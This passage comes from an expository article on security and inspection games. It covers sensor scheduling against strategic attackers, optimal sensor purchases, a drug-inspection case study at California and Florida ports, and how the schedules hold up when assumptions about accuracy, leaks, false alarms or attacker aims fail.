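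If the defender instead ignored damage and counted sixteen equal attacks on sixteen components, fixed positions would seem good enough, with the best sensor at the largest set. An attacker who knew the positions could then limit the detected damage to 72.4. The loss is small because the three best sensors are almost equally accurate. With the accuracies of the original Example 2 (0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2), the same mistake would reduce the detected damage from 48.8 to 42.1.

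### Ten equal attacks again

The basic game is a special case, because ten equal attacks on sixteen components are the same as ten attacks of damage 1 and six of damage 0. The base plan puts five attacks of damage 0 at v1, one of damage 0 and three of damage 1 at v2, and only attacks of damage 1 at the other nodes, so the total damages at the five nodes are 0, 3, 4, 2 and 1.

The averages from v1 are 0, 1.5, 2.33, 2.25 and 2. The highest is 7/3, at v3, so the first group has three nodes, which matches k* = 3 in the basic game. The averages equal the values of L(k) used to find k* there, except for the first, which was −1. The second group is v4, with damage 2, and the third is v5, with damage 1. With the sensors of Example 2, the defender detects 1.8 × 7/3 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.6 attacks and misses 5.4, as before.

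### How the attacker reaches the targets

With attacks of equal damage, the attacker could even out the damage by rotating the leftover attacks. With attacks of unequal damage, it is not obvious that any mixture of plans produces exactly 24.67 at each of three nodes that hold different numbers of attacks. McCann and Dahan prove that such a mixture always exists by constructing it in Algorithm 2.

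The algorithm starts with the base plan at probability 1 and works on one group at a time:

1. Find the last node in the group whose expected damage is below the target, and the next node after it whose expected damage is above the target.
2. In one of the plans in use, exchange all the attacks at the second node for an equal number of less damaging ones at the first. The first node has enough attacks because its monitoring set is at least as large.
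3. Move probability from the old plan to the new one until one of the two nodes reaches its target. If the old plan runs out of probability first, continue with another plan.
4. Repeat until every node in the group is on target.

In the example, v1 starts at 11, v2 at 26 and v3 at 37. The first exchange moves the attacks of damage 1, 1, 1 and 4 from v1 to v2 and those of damage 4, 4, 9 and 9 from v2 to v1, which lowers v2's total by 19. Since v2 has to lose only 1.33 on average, the new plan gets probability 1.33/19 = 0.070. This leaves v1 at an average of 12.33 and v3 at 37. The second exchange, between v1 and v3, lowers v3's total by 30. Since v3 has to lose 12.33 on average, this plan gets probability 12.33/30 = 0.411.

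| Plan | Probability | Attacks at v1 | Attacks at v2 | Attacks at v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base plan | 0.519 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 (total 11) | 4, 4, 9, 9 (26) | 9, 9, 9, 10 (37) |
| First exchange | 0.070 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 (30) | 1, 1, 1, 4 (7) | 9, 9, 9, 10 (37) |
| Second exchange | 0.411 | 4, 9, 9, 9, 10 (41) | 4, 4, 9, 9 (26) | 1, 1, 1, 4 (7) |
| Average damage | | 24.67 | 24.67 | 24.67 |

All three plans keep the same attacks at v4 and v5. Because the exchanges stay within each group, the most damaging attacks remain at the least protected nodes, and every plan is still a best response.

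The proof tracks the order of the attacks to show that a suitable exchange is always available. Among nodes that are not yet on target, every attack at a later node is at least as damaging as every attack at an earlier one, and each round preserves this order. Each round also puts at least one more node on target, so with n nodes in r groups there are at most n − r rounds. The attacker needs at most n − r more plans than there are attacker types, or three plans in this example.

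Algorithm 2, which the defender never has to run, proves that the attacker can reach the targets and hence that no inspection schedule can detect more than the calculated value.

### Several possible attackers

When the attacker's type is unknown, the defender makes a base plan for each type and averages the damages at each node, weighting each type by its probability. The defender then runs Algorithm 1 on these averages.

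Suppose the defender in Example 2 believes that the attacker has ten equal attacks with probability 0.4 and only one with probability 0.6. An attacker with one attack has fifteen attacks of damage 0 and one of damage 1, which the base plan puts at v5:

| Node | Ten attacks | One attack | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v2 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| v3 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| v4 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
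| v5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The averages from v1 are 0, 0.6, 0.933, 0.9 and 0.92, so the first group is again v1 to v3. The averages from v4 are 0.8 and 0.9, so v4 and v5 now form one group. The three best sensors cycle over the first three nodes, as they would against ten attacks, but the fourth sensor alternates between v4 and v5.

This schedule detects 4.5 of ten attacks on average, and it detects a single attack with probability 0.1. The overall average is 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.86 detected attacks a day. The best schedule against ten attacks and the best schedule against one would each average 1.84. A defender who knew the number of attacks each day could switch between those two schedules and detect an average of 0.4 × 4.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.08. Knowing the attacker's type would therefore increase detections by 0.22 a day, or 12 per cent.

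Intelligence has this value only because the defender's best schedule differs between the two types of attacker. If the attacker had either ten or twelve attacks, the same schedule would be best in both cases, and knowing the number would not help the defender detect more.

The value is an average over attacker types, so the defender may do badly against a particular type. Here a single attack escapes with probability 0.9, compared with 0.6 under the schedule designed for a single attack. The order of play still makes no difference, so the average holds even if each type of attacker has studied the schedule before choosing targets.

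### Why hiding the sensors' accuracies does not help

As in the basic game, the defender gains nothing by keeping the sensors' accuracies secret. Algorithms 1 and 2 use only the damages, their probabilities and the sizes of the monitoring sets, so the attacker does not even need to know how many sensors the defender has. Every type of defender also moves its ranked sensors with the same probabilities.

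Suppose the defender of the network with damage 108 has either the four sensors above or an older set with accuracies 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first set detects 73.8 on average and the older set 36.5. An attacker who learns which set is in use cannot reduce either number, because both sets protect the nodes in the same order.

The result assumes that damage depends on the attack, not on the target. Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, study the case in which damage depends on the target, and find that secrecy can benefit the defender. In their example, a police station has either one or two patrol units, with equal probability, to protect three districts. A successful attack causes a loss of 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and a patrol in the attacked district always stops the attack.

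With one unit, the police alternate at random between A and B, and the attacker expects to cause damage of 6. With two visible units, they protect A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, which holds the expected damage to 1.5 everywhere. If the second unit wears plain clothes, the attacker sees one unit and cannot tell whether there is another. Attacking A or B then causes expected damage of 6 if there is one unit and 0 if there are two. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3, more than the 2 from attacking C. The attacker therefore chooses A or B. Since the police cover both on two-unit days, hiding the second unit reduces the expected damage on those days from 1.5 to 0.

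Secrecy works here because the number of units affects where the attacker wants to strike. An attacker who knew about both units would attack C three-quarters of the time in equilibrium. Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, a defender of any type does at least as well when it can disguise units as when it reveals everything. The advantage can disappear if the game is not zero-sum. If the police also gain 8 from stopping an attack in C, they average 0.5 with two visible units and 0 with a hidden one.

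A pipeline operator, whose trunk lines matter more than its side branches, is closer to the police station than to the customs agency.

### Which sensors to buy

Before the game starts, the defender decides which sensors to buy. Each possible purchase leads to a different game, but the attacker's equilibrium strategy does not depend on the sensors, even if the attacker sees the purchase. The target damages therefore stay the same whatever the defender buys, and a sensor of accuracy λ in a group with target damage D always adds λ × D to the expected damage detected.

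McCann and Dahan show that the best purchase is the solution of a knapsack problem, in which a buyer chooses the most valuable set of goods that fits a limited budget. The defender chooses how many sensors of each kind to buy for each group to maximise the total of λ × D, without exceeding the budget or giving any group more sensors than nodes. At the optimum, the more accurate sensors automatically go to the groups with higher targets, because otherwise swapping two sensors would increase the total.

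Dynamic programming solves the problem exactly. Let V(i, B) be the most damage the defender can detect at the first i nodes with budget B. Node vi gets either no sensor or one of the kinds on sale, so V(i, B) is the largest of V(i − 1, B) and, for each affordable kind, V(i − 1, B − its cost) + its accuracy × Di. The algorithm computes these values one node at a time.

McCann and Dahan use the following price list in their study of ports. The last column shows the cost of each percentage point of accuracy:

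| Inspection team | Accuracy | Annual cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shepherds | 86.8% | $400,000 | $4,608 |
| English cocker spaniel | 82% | $360,000 | $4,390 |
| X-ray scanners | 80% | $330,000 | $4,125 |
| Labrador retriever | 78.8% | $315,000 | $3,997 |
| Terrier | 67% | $200,000 | $2,985 |
| Police trainees | 50% | $150,000 | $3,000 |

All prices are multiples of $5,000, so a budget of $1 million has only 201 levels to consider. With ten ports and seven choices for each, filling the table takes about 14,000 comparisons. McCann and Dahan call the method pseudo-polynomial because its running time grows with the budget measured in these units.

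Buying as many as possible of the team with the lowest cost per point can be a mistake. Suppose the defender of the five-node network with damage 108 had $700,000 to spend on these teams. Three terrier teams would detect 0.67 × 3 × 24.67 = 49.6 points on average and leave $100,000, which is too little for another team. The best purchase is two terrier teams and two trainee teams, which use the whole budget and detect 56.4 points on average.

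### Drug inspections at American ports

The port study applies all of this to ten ports in California and eight in Florida. A drug agency has $1 million a year for inspection teams, which it moves between ports every week, with at most one team at a port. A cartel ships fentanyl, heroin, cocaine, methamphetamine and cannabis in one-kilogram bags. The study counts a bag's selling price as the damage it does.

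A team can inspect at most 3.8 per cent of a port's containers in a week, so its effective accuracy is 0.038 times the accuracy given in the price list. Even the German shepherds therefore detect only 3.3 per cent of the drugs that pass through their port.

The agency does not know what the cartel will ship. McCann and Dahan give the cartel six types, one for each year from 2017 to 2022, based on the estimated quantities of each drug that entered the country that year. They measure the agency's uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 1 if the agency considers all six types equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one. The entropy is 0.90 if the agency has ruled out one type and considers the other five equally likely, and 0.39 if it has narrowed the choice to two equally likely types.

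Reducing entropy from 1 to 0 raises the value of drugs detected by an average of $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida. The total value of drugs shipped hardly changes with entropy, so the increase comes from better purchases and placement. Most of the increase comes from the later reductions in entropy. In California, reducing entropy from 1 to 0.9 adds almost nothing compared with reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3. McCann and Dahan suggest that an agency may need a minimum of insight into the cartel before further intelligence becomes useful.

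### What the dollar figures depend on

The container traffic and the drug seizures are real data, but several inputs that determine the dollar figures are assumptions.

**Room for smuggling.** McCann and Dahan assume that 15 per cent of inbound containers come from regions that the cartel controls, that it can use 30 per cent of those, and that each holds up to 10 kg. This gives 0.45 kg per inbound container, or about 17,300 kg a week at Long Beach and 365 kg at Sacramento. Intelligence is valuable because of these limits. If the ports had so much room that the cartel could always spread the damage evenly over all of them, every type would lead to the same purchases and the same schedule, and intelligence would be worth nothing. Changing any of the three numbers could therefore change the result considerably, and not necessarily in proportion.

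The study estimates drug imports by dividing seizures by an interdiction rate of 10 per cent, then allocates them to states in proportion to container traffic. Since no port detects more than 3.3 per cent, a gain of $20.04 million is possible only if the model has drugs worth at least $600 million a year passing through California's ports.

**The inspection rate.** The dollar figures are proportional to the 3.8 per cent inspection rate, so halving the rate would halve the gain. The calculation also treats the inspected containers as a random sample of those in the port. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Supply Chain Security* (2012) that customs software gives each shipment a risk score and officers then do their own research before deciding what to examine. If they choose well, they find more drugs than they would in a random sample. However, GAO found that the customs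 agency had done little to test whether the scores identify risky shipments. Better data on inspection rates may be hard to get. In 2025, GAO reported that the agency had not clearly defined or reported its results on inspection rates for large scanners.

The accuracy figures for dogs come from Jezierski and colleagues (2014), but the price list cites no source for the costs or for the trainees' 50 per cent accuracy. Rice and Velasco found in *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds* that German shepherds and Belgian Malinois correctly signalled drugs more than 90 per cent of the time. This is close to the 86.8 per cent in the price list, but they tested the dogs in their normal training environments, and a container yard may be harder. The study also gives each team the same accuracy for all five drugs.

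**The agency's beliefs.** McCann and Dahan simulated the probabilities of the six types instead of getting them from an agency. For each state, they generated two million sets by drawing a random number for each type, raising the numbers to a chosen power and scaling them to add up to 1. A higher power tends to produce more certain beliefs. The gains of $20.04 million and $7.38 million are from moving from complete ignorance about the six types to complete certainty. A real agency would start with some knowledge and never reach certainty, and next year's cargo may not resemble any of the six years, so the agency's gain within the model would normally be smaller. The study also does not deduct the cost of the intelligence.

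### Opposite purchases in California and Florida

The two states also differ in what the agency should buy. In Florida, an uncertain agency buys many cheap, less accurate teams, then switches to fewer, more accurate ones as it learns more. In California, it starts with a few accurate teams and moves towards a larger number of cheaper ones.

McCann and Dahan attribute the difference to how traffic is distributed. Long Beach and Los Angeles handle 75.8 per cent of California's containers, while Florida's two largest ports handle 40.9 per cent of that state's. An uncertain agency in California concentrates its teams on the two big ports, and with intelligence it can tell when valuable cargo is likely to go to smaller ones. In Florida, an uncertain agency has to spread its teams over many medium-sized ports, and with intelligence it can concentrate them.

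The price list shows how such a switch can happen. One million dollars buys either five terrier teams, or two German shepherd teams and one terrier team. If the target damage is the same at five ports, the five terrier teams detect more, because their accuracies add up to 3.35 compared with 2.41. If almost all the target damage is at two ports, the German shepherds detect more, because the accuracies at those ports add up to 1.74 compared with 1.34 for terriers. The five terrier teams become the better purchase when the target damage at each of the other three ports exceeds about 30 per cent of that at each of the first two.

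These purchases are less sensitive to the assumptions than the dollar figures are. Doubling the inspection rate or all the drug prices would double the value of every possible purchase, so the best one would stay the same. But the purchases do depend on the price list and the assumed room for smuggling. The traffic explanation is also based on only two states, which differ in number of ports and volume of trade as well as in distribution of traffic. A test that changed only the distribution of traffic would show how much of the difference it causes.

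## Testing the schedule when the assumptions fail

The results of the port study depend on inputs that nobody has measured, and those of a daily schedule can too. Sensors may be less accurate than their labels state, placements may leak, and an attacker may have a goal other than maximising the number of undetected attacks. Recalculating Example 2 shows the effect of each failure. In that example, the sensors with accuracies 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 cycle over v1, v2 and v3, the sensor with accuracy 0.2 stays at v4, and 5.4 of ten attacks go undetected on average.

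### Wrong accuracies

Suppose the best sensor's true accuracy is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The detection probability at the first three nodes falls from 0.6 to 0.533, and the expected number of undetected attacks rises to 10 − 1.6 × 7/3 − 0.4 = 5.87. The schedule is still optimal because it depends only on which sensor is worst.

Each 0.1 of accuracy lost by one of the three cycling sensors lets another 0.1 × 7/3 = 0.23 attacks a day go undetected, and the same loss at v4 adds 0.2. A complete failure does limited damage to the schedule. If the best sensor stops working and nobody notices, 7.5 attacks go undetected, compared with 7.43 if the defender knew about the failure but could not repair the sensor. If the sensors were in fixed positions with the broken one at v1, an attacker who knew this could get 8.8 attacks through.

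Errors in the assumed accuracies are hard to notice, because a missed attack leaves no record unless its damage comes to light. The defender can test a sensor by staging attacks. If a sensor with an assumed accuracy of 0.9 misses seven or more of 30 staged attacks, the assumption is probably wrong. A sensor with a true accuracy of 0.9 would miss that many less than 3 per cent of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 0.7 would do so 84 per cent of the time.

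### Wrong ranking

An error that changes the ranking of the sensors is more serious. Suppose the sensor at v4, assumed to be the least accurate, has a true accuracy of 0.7. Node v4 is then better protected than v1, v2 and v3, so the attacker avoids it, attacks v5 once and makes the other nine attacks at those three nodes. The expected number of undetected attacks is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6. A defender who knew the true accuracies would cycle the sensors with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and leave the one with 0.4 at v4, which would reduce the expected number to 4.3.

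The table shows how the loss depends on the true accuracy of the sensor at v4. The last column is for a schedule that needs no ranking, in which all four sensors cycle over v1 to v4:

| True accuracy of the sensor at v4 | Undetected attacks with the original schedule | With the best schedule | With all four sensors cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.05 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.53 | 4.6 |
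| 0.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.38 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.83 | 3.93 |

When accuracy at v4 is up to 0.4, the ranking is still right and the defender loses nothing. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the loss is small, because the attacker still attacks v4 and the misplaced sensor faces two attacks a day instead of 7/3. Above 0.6 the attacker avoids v4, and any further accuracy there has no benefit.

Cycling all four sensors adds 0.1 undetected attacks a day if the labels are right, but prevents 0.22 if the doubtful sensor's accuracy is really 0.7. If the attacker knows the true accuracy, cycling all four reduces the expected number of undetected attacks when the defender puts the chance of such an error above 31 per cent. If neither side knows the true accuracy, the defender can rank the sensors by their average accuracy over the possible cases, because the expected number of undetected attacks is linear in each accuracy.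 A sensor that might have accuracy 0.2 or 0.7 should then join the cycle if the chance of 0.7 is above 40 per cent.

### Leaked placements

An attacker who sees each day's placement before choosing targets gets 6.53 attacks through on average, the same as against a predictable rotation. If the placement leaks on a fraction q of days, the average is 5.4 + 1.13q. The best fixed placement leaves 6.5 attacks undetected every day, so random placement is better unless the leak occurs on more than 97 per cent of days.

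The detection log can reveal such a leak. On a normal day the best sensor detects 0.9 × 7/3 = 2.1 attacks on average. An attacker who knows the placement always avoids that sensor, so it detects nothing, and total detections fall from 4.6 to 3.47. A broken sensor would also detect nothing, but a staged attack can show whether the sensor works.

Ticket inspection in Munich may have suffered from a leak of this kind. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models it as a game in which fines exactly cover the cost of inspection at equilibrium. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before a check began.

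A partial leak leaves the defender more room to respond. *Security Games with Information Leakage* gives an example with four targets and two guards, in which the attacker can always see whether target 1 has a guard. Without the leak, the best schedule guards targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, and the defender's expected payoff is 0. With the leak, the payoff depends on how the defender combines the guards:

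- Guarding either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4 gives −4/3, because seeing target 1 reveals the whole placement.
- Spreading the same probabilities over all six pairs gives −8/9.
- Always guarding target 1, and sending the other guard to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each, gives −1/3, which is the best possible.

In the best schedule the attacker learns nothing, because target 1 looks the same every day. The same idea works in Example 2 if the attacker can always see which sensor is at v1. The defender can keep the sensor with accuracy 0.5 there and cycle the other three over v2, v3 and v4. All four nodes then have a detection probability of 0.5, and 5.5 attacks go undetected. Shuffling the three best sensors over the first three nodes leaves 6.15 attacks undetected against the same attacker. The fixed placement does this well partly because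 the other three sensors happen to have an average accuracy of 0.5.

The defender has to know which target leaks. If the attacker can see v2 instead of v1, the schedule designed for v1 leaves 6.43 attacks undetected, while shuffling leaves 6.0. Xu and colleagues warn that an attacker might exploit this by spreading false information about the leak, which is another reason for their high-entropy schedules.

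Computing the best response to a known leak can also be difficult. The 2015 paper proves that finding the best placement to add during column generation is NP-hard even when only one target leaks at a time. The problem is manageable if only a few targets could ever leak, but each additional one roughly doubles the work.

### Correlated misses

Bahamondes and Dahan note that sunlight, rain and strong wind can impair the view from a drone. The model treats all misses as independent, but bad weather may cause one drone to miss several attacks, or several drones to miss attacks on the same day.

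With disjoint monitoring sets, correlation leaves the average unchanged but affects the risk of a very bad day. Suppose the sensors in Example 2 are in the order 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 at v1 to v4, and the attacker makes 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 attacks at the five nodes:

| Relation between misses | Expected undetected attacks | Standard deviation | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 5.1 | 1.25 | 1 in 17,000 |
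| Each sensor detects every attack at its node or none | 5.1 | 1.85 | 1 in 42 |
| In addition, a better sensor fails only when all worse ones fail | 5.1 | 2.84 | 1 in 10 |

A defender who cares only about the average can ignore the difference. But if ten successful attacks on one day would do more than ten times the damage of one, for example because a gas network loses its backup routes, the average is the wrong objective and the equilibrium schedule may not be the best.

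When monitoring sets overlap, correlation also affects the average. The probability that sensors with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 both miss an attack is 0.05 only if they are independent. It can be as low as 0, if the weaker sensor detects everything the better one misses, or as high as 0.1, if the weaker sensor detects none of those attacks and so adds nothing. In general, the probability is 0.05 + 0.15ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two misses and lies between −1/3 and 1/3.

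In the triangle network from the section on overlapping sets, the two sensors each have an accuracy of 0.8. The equilibrium puts both in the triangle on 5 days out of 21, and a single attack goes undetected with probability 0.390 if they fail independently. If they always fail together on a pipe they both watch, two sensors are no more likely to detect an attack there than one. Under the schedule given earlier, both watch the pipe between v1 and v2 on those 5 days, so the attacker hits that pipe and escapes with probability 0.429.

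A defender who knows about the correlation can reduce this to 0.4 by putting both sensors in the triangle on a quarter of days, choosing each pair of junctions equally often. On the other days, one sensor is at v4 and the other is equally likely to be at each of the triangle's junctions. The defender puts both sensors in the triangle slightly more often than before. The second sensor is still needed there to reach the third pipe.

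The defender can measure the correlation by staging attacks within range of both sensors. In 100 staged attacks, independent sensors with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 would both miss about five, while sensors with the same accuracies and the highest possible correlation would both miss about ten.

### False alarms

The basic model counts only misses, so a sensor that raised an alarm every day would look perfect. Inspection games have accounted for both misses and false alarms since the early work on arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspected party, rather than nature, determines which hypothesis is true, knowing that a test may follow.

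Avenhaus gives a simple version for arms control treaties. An inspector, here the defender, decides whether to inspect a state, which decides whether to violate the treaty. An inspection detects a violation with probability λ and raises a false alarm with probability α if there is none. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Defender | Inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| No violation, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| False alarm | −W | −N |
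| Detected violation | −H′ | −P |
| Undetected violation | −H | G |

The penalty P is larger than the nuisance N of a false alarm. For the defender, an undetected violation is worse than a detected one, which is worse than a false alarm, so H > H′ > W. Inspection adds no loss of its own.

If inspection deters violations at all, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. When the state never violates, the defender would rather not inspect and risk a false alarm. When the defender never inspects, the state violates. In equilibrium each side makes the other indifferent, which gives

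probability of a violation = αW / (αW + λ(H − H′))

probability of an inspection = G / (λ(G + P) − αN)

The second formula applies when it gives a number below 1. If it gives more than 1, the state always violates, because even an inspection that is sure to happen does not deter it.

With λ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and illustrative payoffs G = 10, P = 20, N = 1, H = 10, H′ = 2 and W = 1, the defender inspects with probability 0.371 and the state violates with probability 0.0069, about once in 145 periods. Doubling the false-alarm rate almost doubles the rate of violations but hardly changes the rate of inspections. False alarms lower the defender's expected payoff from inspecting, so violations must be more frequent for inspecting to be worthwhile.

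Most alarms are false in this equilibrium. The ratio of true to false alarms is W to H − H′, here 1 to 8, for any α and λ. A better sensor lowers the number of violations but leaves the ratio the same, so a high proportion of false alarms does not prove that the sensor is bad.

The defender can do better by announcing the inspection probability and keeping to it. If that probability is just above 0.371, the state prefers to comply, and the defender loses only from occasional false alarms. The expected loss is then 0.371 × 0.05 = 0.019, compared with 0.069 in the equilibrium without commitment.

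Avenhaus also lets the defender choose and announce the false-alarm rate, α, with an inspection in every period. A more sensitive detector catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of detecting a violation, λ, is the square root of α. With the same payoffs, the state complies once α reaches about 11.4 per cent, although the detector then catches only 34 per cent of violations. The defender loses 0.114 per period at this threshold. If α is slightly lower, the state violates every time and the loss rises to about 7.3, so a defender who is unsure of the state's payoffs should set α somewhat above the calculated threshold.

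The effect of false alarms on the sensor schedule depends on where they occur. If a sensor raises them at the same rate at every node, they do the same harm wherever it is placed, so the schedule does not change. The defender only has to decide whether to use the sensor. The weakest sensor in Example 2 detects 0.4 attacks a day, so the defender should leave it idle if its daily false alarms outweigh the value of detecting 0.4 attacks. If some nodes cause more false alarms than others, the defender can include the expected loss from each placement in the objective of the linear program. This works even if the attacker does not care about false alarms, because the added loss depends only on the defender's choice and leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged.

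*A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) includes false alarms, monitoring costs and attack costs in a game on a computer network whose nodes differ in value. Chen and Leneutre find that a rational attacker ignores the less valuable nodes, so the defender need not monitor them. When the attacker has few resources, the defender may leave some monitoring capacity unused or not monitor at all. This doesn't happen in the basic sensor game, because using a sensor has no cost in that game.

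False alarms can also give away information. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study a factory that may start polluting at any time during a period of length 1. The inspector has one unannounced inspection, and a perfect check follows at the end of the period. The inspector wants to minimise the time between the start of the pollution and its detection. If the inspection raises a false alarm, the factory knows that no other will come before the end and starts polluting at once. In equilibrium the expected delay is

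[α + λ(1 − α)^((λ + α)/α)] / (λ + α)

A perfect inspection gives a delay of 1/e = 0.368. With λ = 0.9 and no false alarms, the delay rises to 0.407, and adding false alarms at α = 0.05 raises it to 0.410. At these rates, misses lengthen the delay much more than false alarms do.

### Attackers with other aims

In the basic game the attacker makes all ten attacks because a failed attack carries no penalty. Suppose instead that each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.55 of the value of a success, so an attack is worth making only if its chance of escaping detection is above 0.55. Under the schedule for Example 2, that chance is only 0.4 at the first three nodes, so the attacker avoids them but still attacks v4 and v5. The attacker makes three attacks, and 2.6 succeed on average.

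Cycling all four sensors over v1 to v4 now works much better. The chance of escaping detection is 0.5 at those nodes, so the attacker hits only v5 and one attack succeeds. Spreading the sensors over all five nodes would be much worse, because the chance would be 0.6 everywhere and all ten attacks would be worthwhile. The defender gains most by bringing as many components as possible just past the threshold for deterrence.

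This deterrence works only if the attacker knows the schedule. If the attacker only ever attacked v5, a defender who could change the schedule secretly would move the best sensor there. An attacker who expected that would return to the other nodes. The defender may therefore want to publish the schedule's probabilities but keep each day's placement secret.

Korzhyk and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes use the same strategy whether or not the attacker has observed it. In their security games, guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two may value the targets differently. They prove that if there is only one attack, and a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of it, every strategy that is optimal against an attacker who observes it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who does not. In these games the defender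 should minimise the attacker's best expected payoff, as in a zero-sum game, and needs to know only how the attacker values the targets.

A sensor whose detection rate depends on the node fits this model if the monitoring sets are disjoint and all components at a node have the same value. Each node then counts as one target. If the components at a node differ in value, the condition on groups fails, because a sensor cannot monitor only some of them.

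With several attacks the result can fail even when each guard protects a single target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one guard and two attacks:

| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 / −11 | 1 / 3 |
| 2 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 is terrible for the defender, but guarding it reduces the loss by only 1. When both sides move simultaneously, the attacker always hits target 1 and the defender guards targets 2 and 3 half the time each, which gives the defender an expected payoff of −12.5. A defender who can commit to a strategy in advance guards target 1 with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/6 each. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, and guarding target 1 slightly more often is enough to divert both attacks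 to targets 2 and 3. This raises the defender's payoff to about −5.

If the attacker does not see the commitment and attacks as in the simultaneous game, the defender gets −12.83. Committing therefore gains 7.5 if the attacker is watching and loses 0.33 if not. In this example, committing is worthwhile if there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that the attacker is watching.

To see how common such conflicts are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack, the commitment strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, even when guards had to protect fixed groups of targets. With two or three attacks, it failed in many games across a wide range of settings. The payoffs were random, so these frequencies may not apply to real networks.

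They leave open what the defender should do in such cases if it is unclear whether the attacker can observe the strategy. As a starting point, they propose a larger game in which the attacker observes the strategy with a known probability. If a commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, it remains optimal in the larger game whatever that probability is. Otherwise the defender has to solve the larger game directly, and they describe no method that works well for large networks.

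### Learning over time

In the zero-sum game, the equilibrium schedule already allows for an attacker who has learned its probabilities from experience. The defender may also want to learn the sensors' true accuracies, which show up only in use. McCann and Dahan, like Bahamondes and Dahan, assume that the defender knows these accuracies from the start, so their theorems do not cover a defender who has to estimate the accuracies while the attacker reacts.

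If the defender eventually discovers the damage from missed attacks, they can count the detected and missed attacks for each sensor. Large errors in the assumed accuracies should then be easy to find. At two attacks a day, the sensor at v4 faces ten attacks in five days. It would detect five or more of them only 3 per cent of the time if its accuracy were 0.2, compared with 95 per cent if its accuracy were 0.7.

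A strategic attacker may not supply the data needed to estimate the sensor's accuracy. If the accuracy really is 0.7 and the attacker knows it, there will be no attacks at v4 to learn from. Their absence would be a clue that an assumption is wrong, because the equilibrium attack strategy hits both components at v4 every day. An attacker could also make a few clumsy attacks so that a poor sensor looks good. Staged attacks avoid both problems if they resemble real ones.

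Small differences in accuracy take much longer to detect, but they matter less. To distinguish a sensor of accuracy 0.45 from one of 0.40 with reasonable confidence, the defender would need to observe nearly 800 attacks on each, which would take more than a year at v4. If the defender kept the better sensor at v4 by mistake, they would miss only 0.05/3 = 0.017 more attacks a day, or about six a year.
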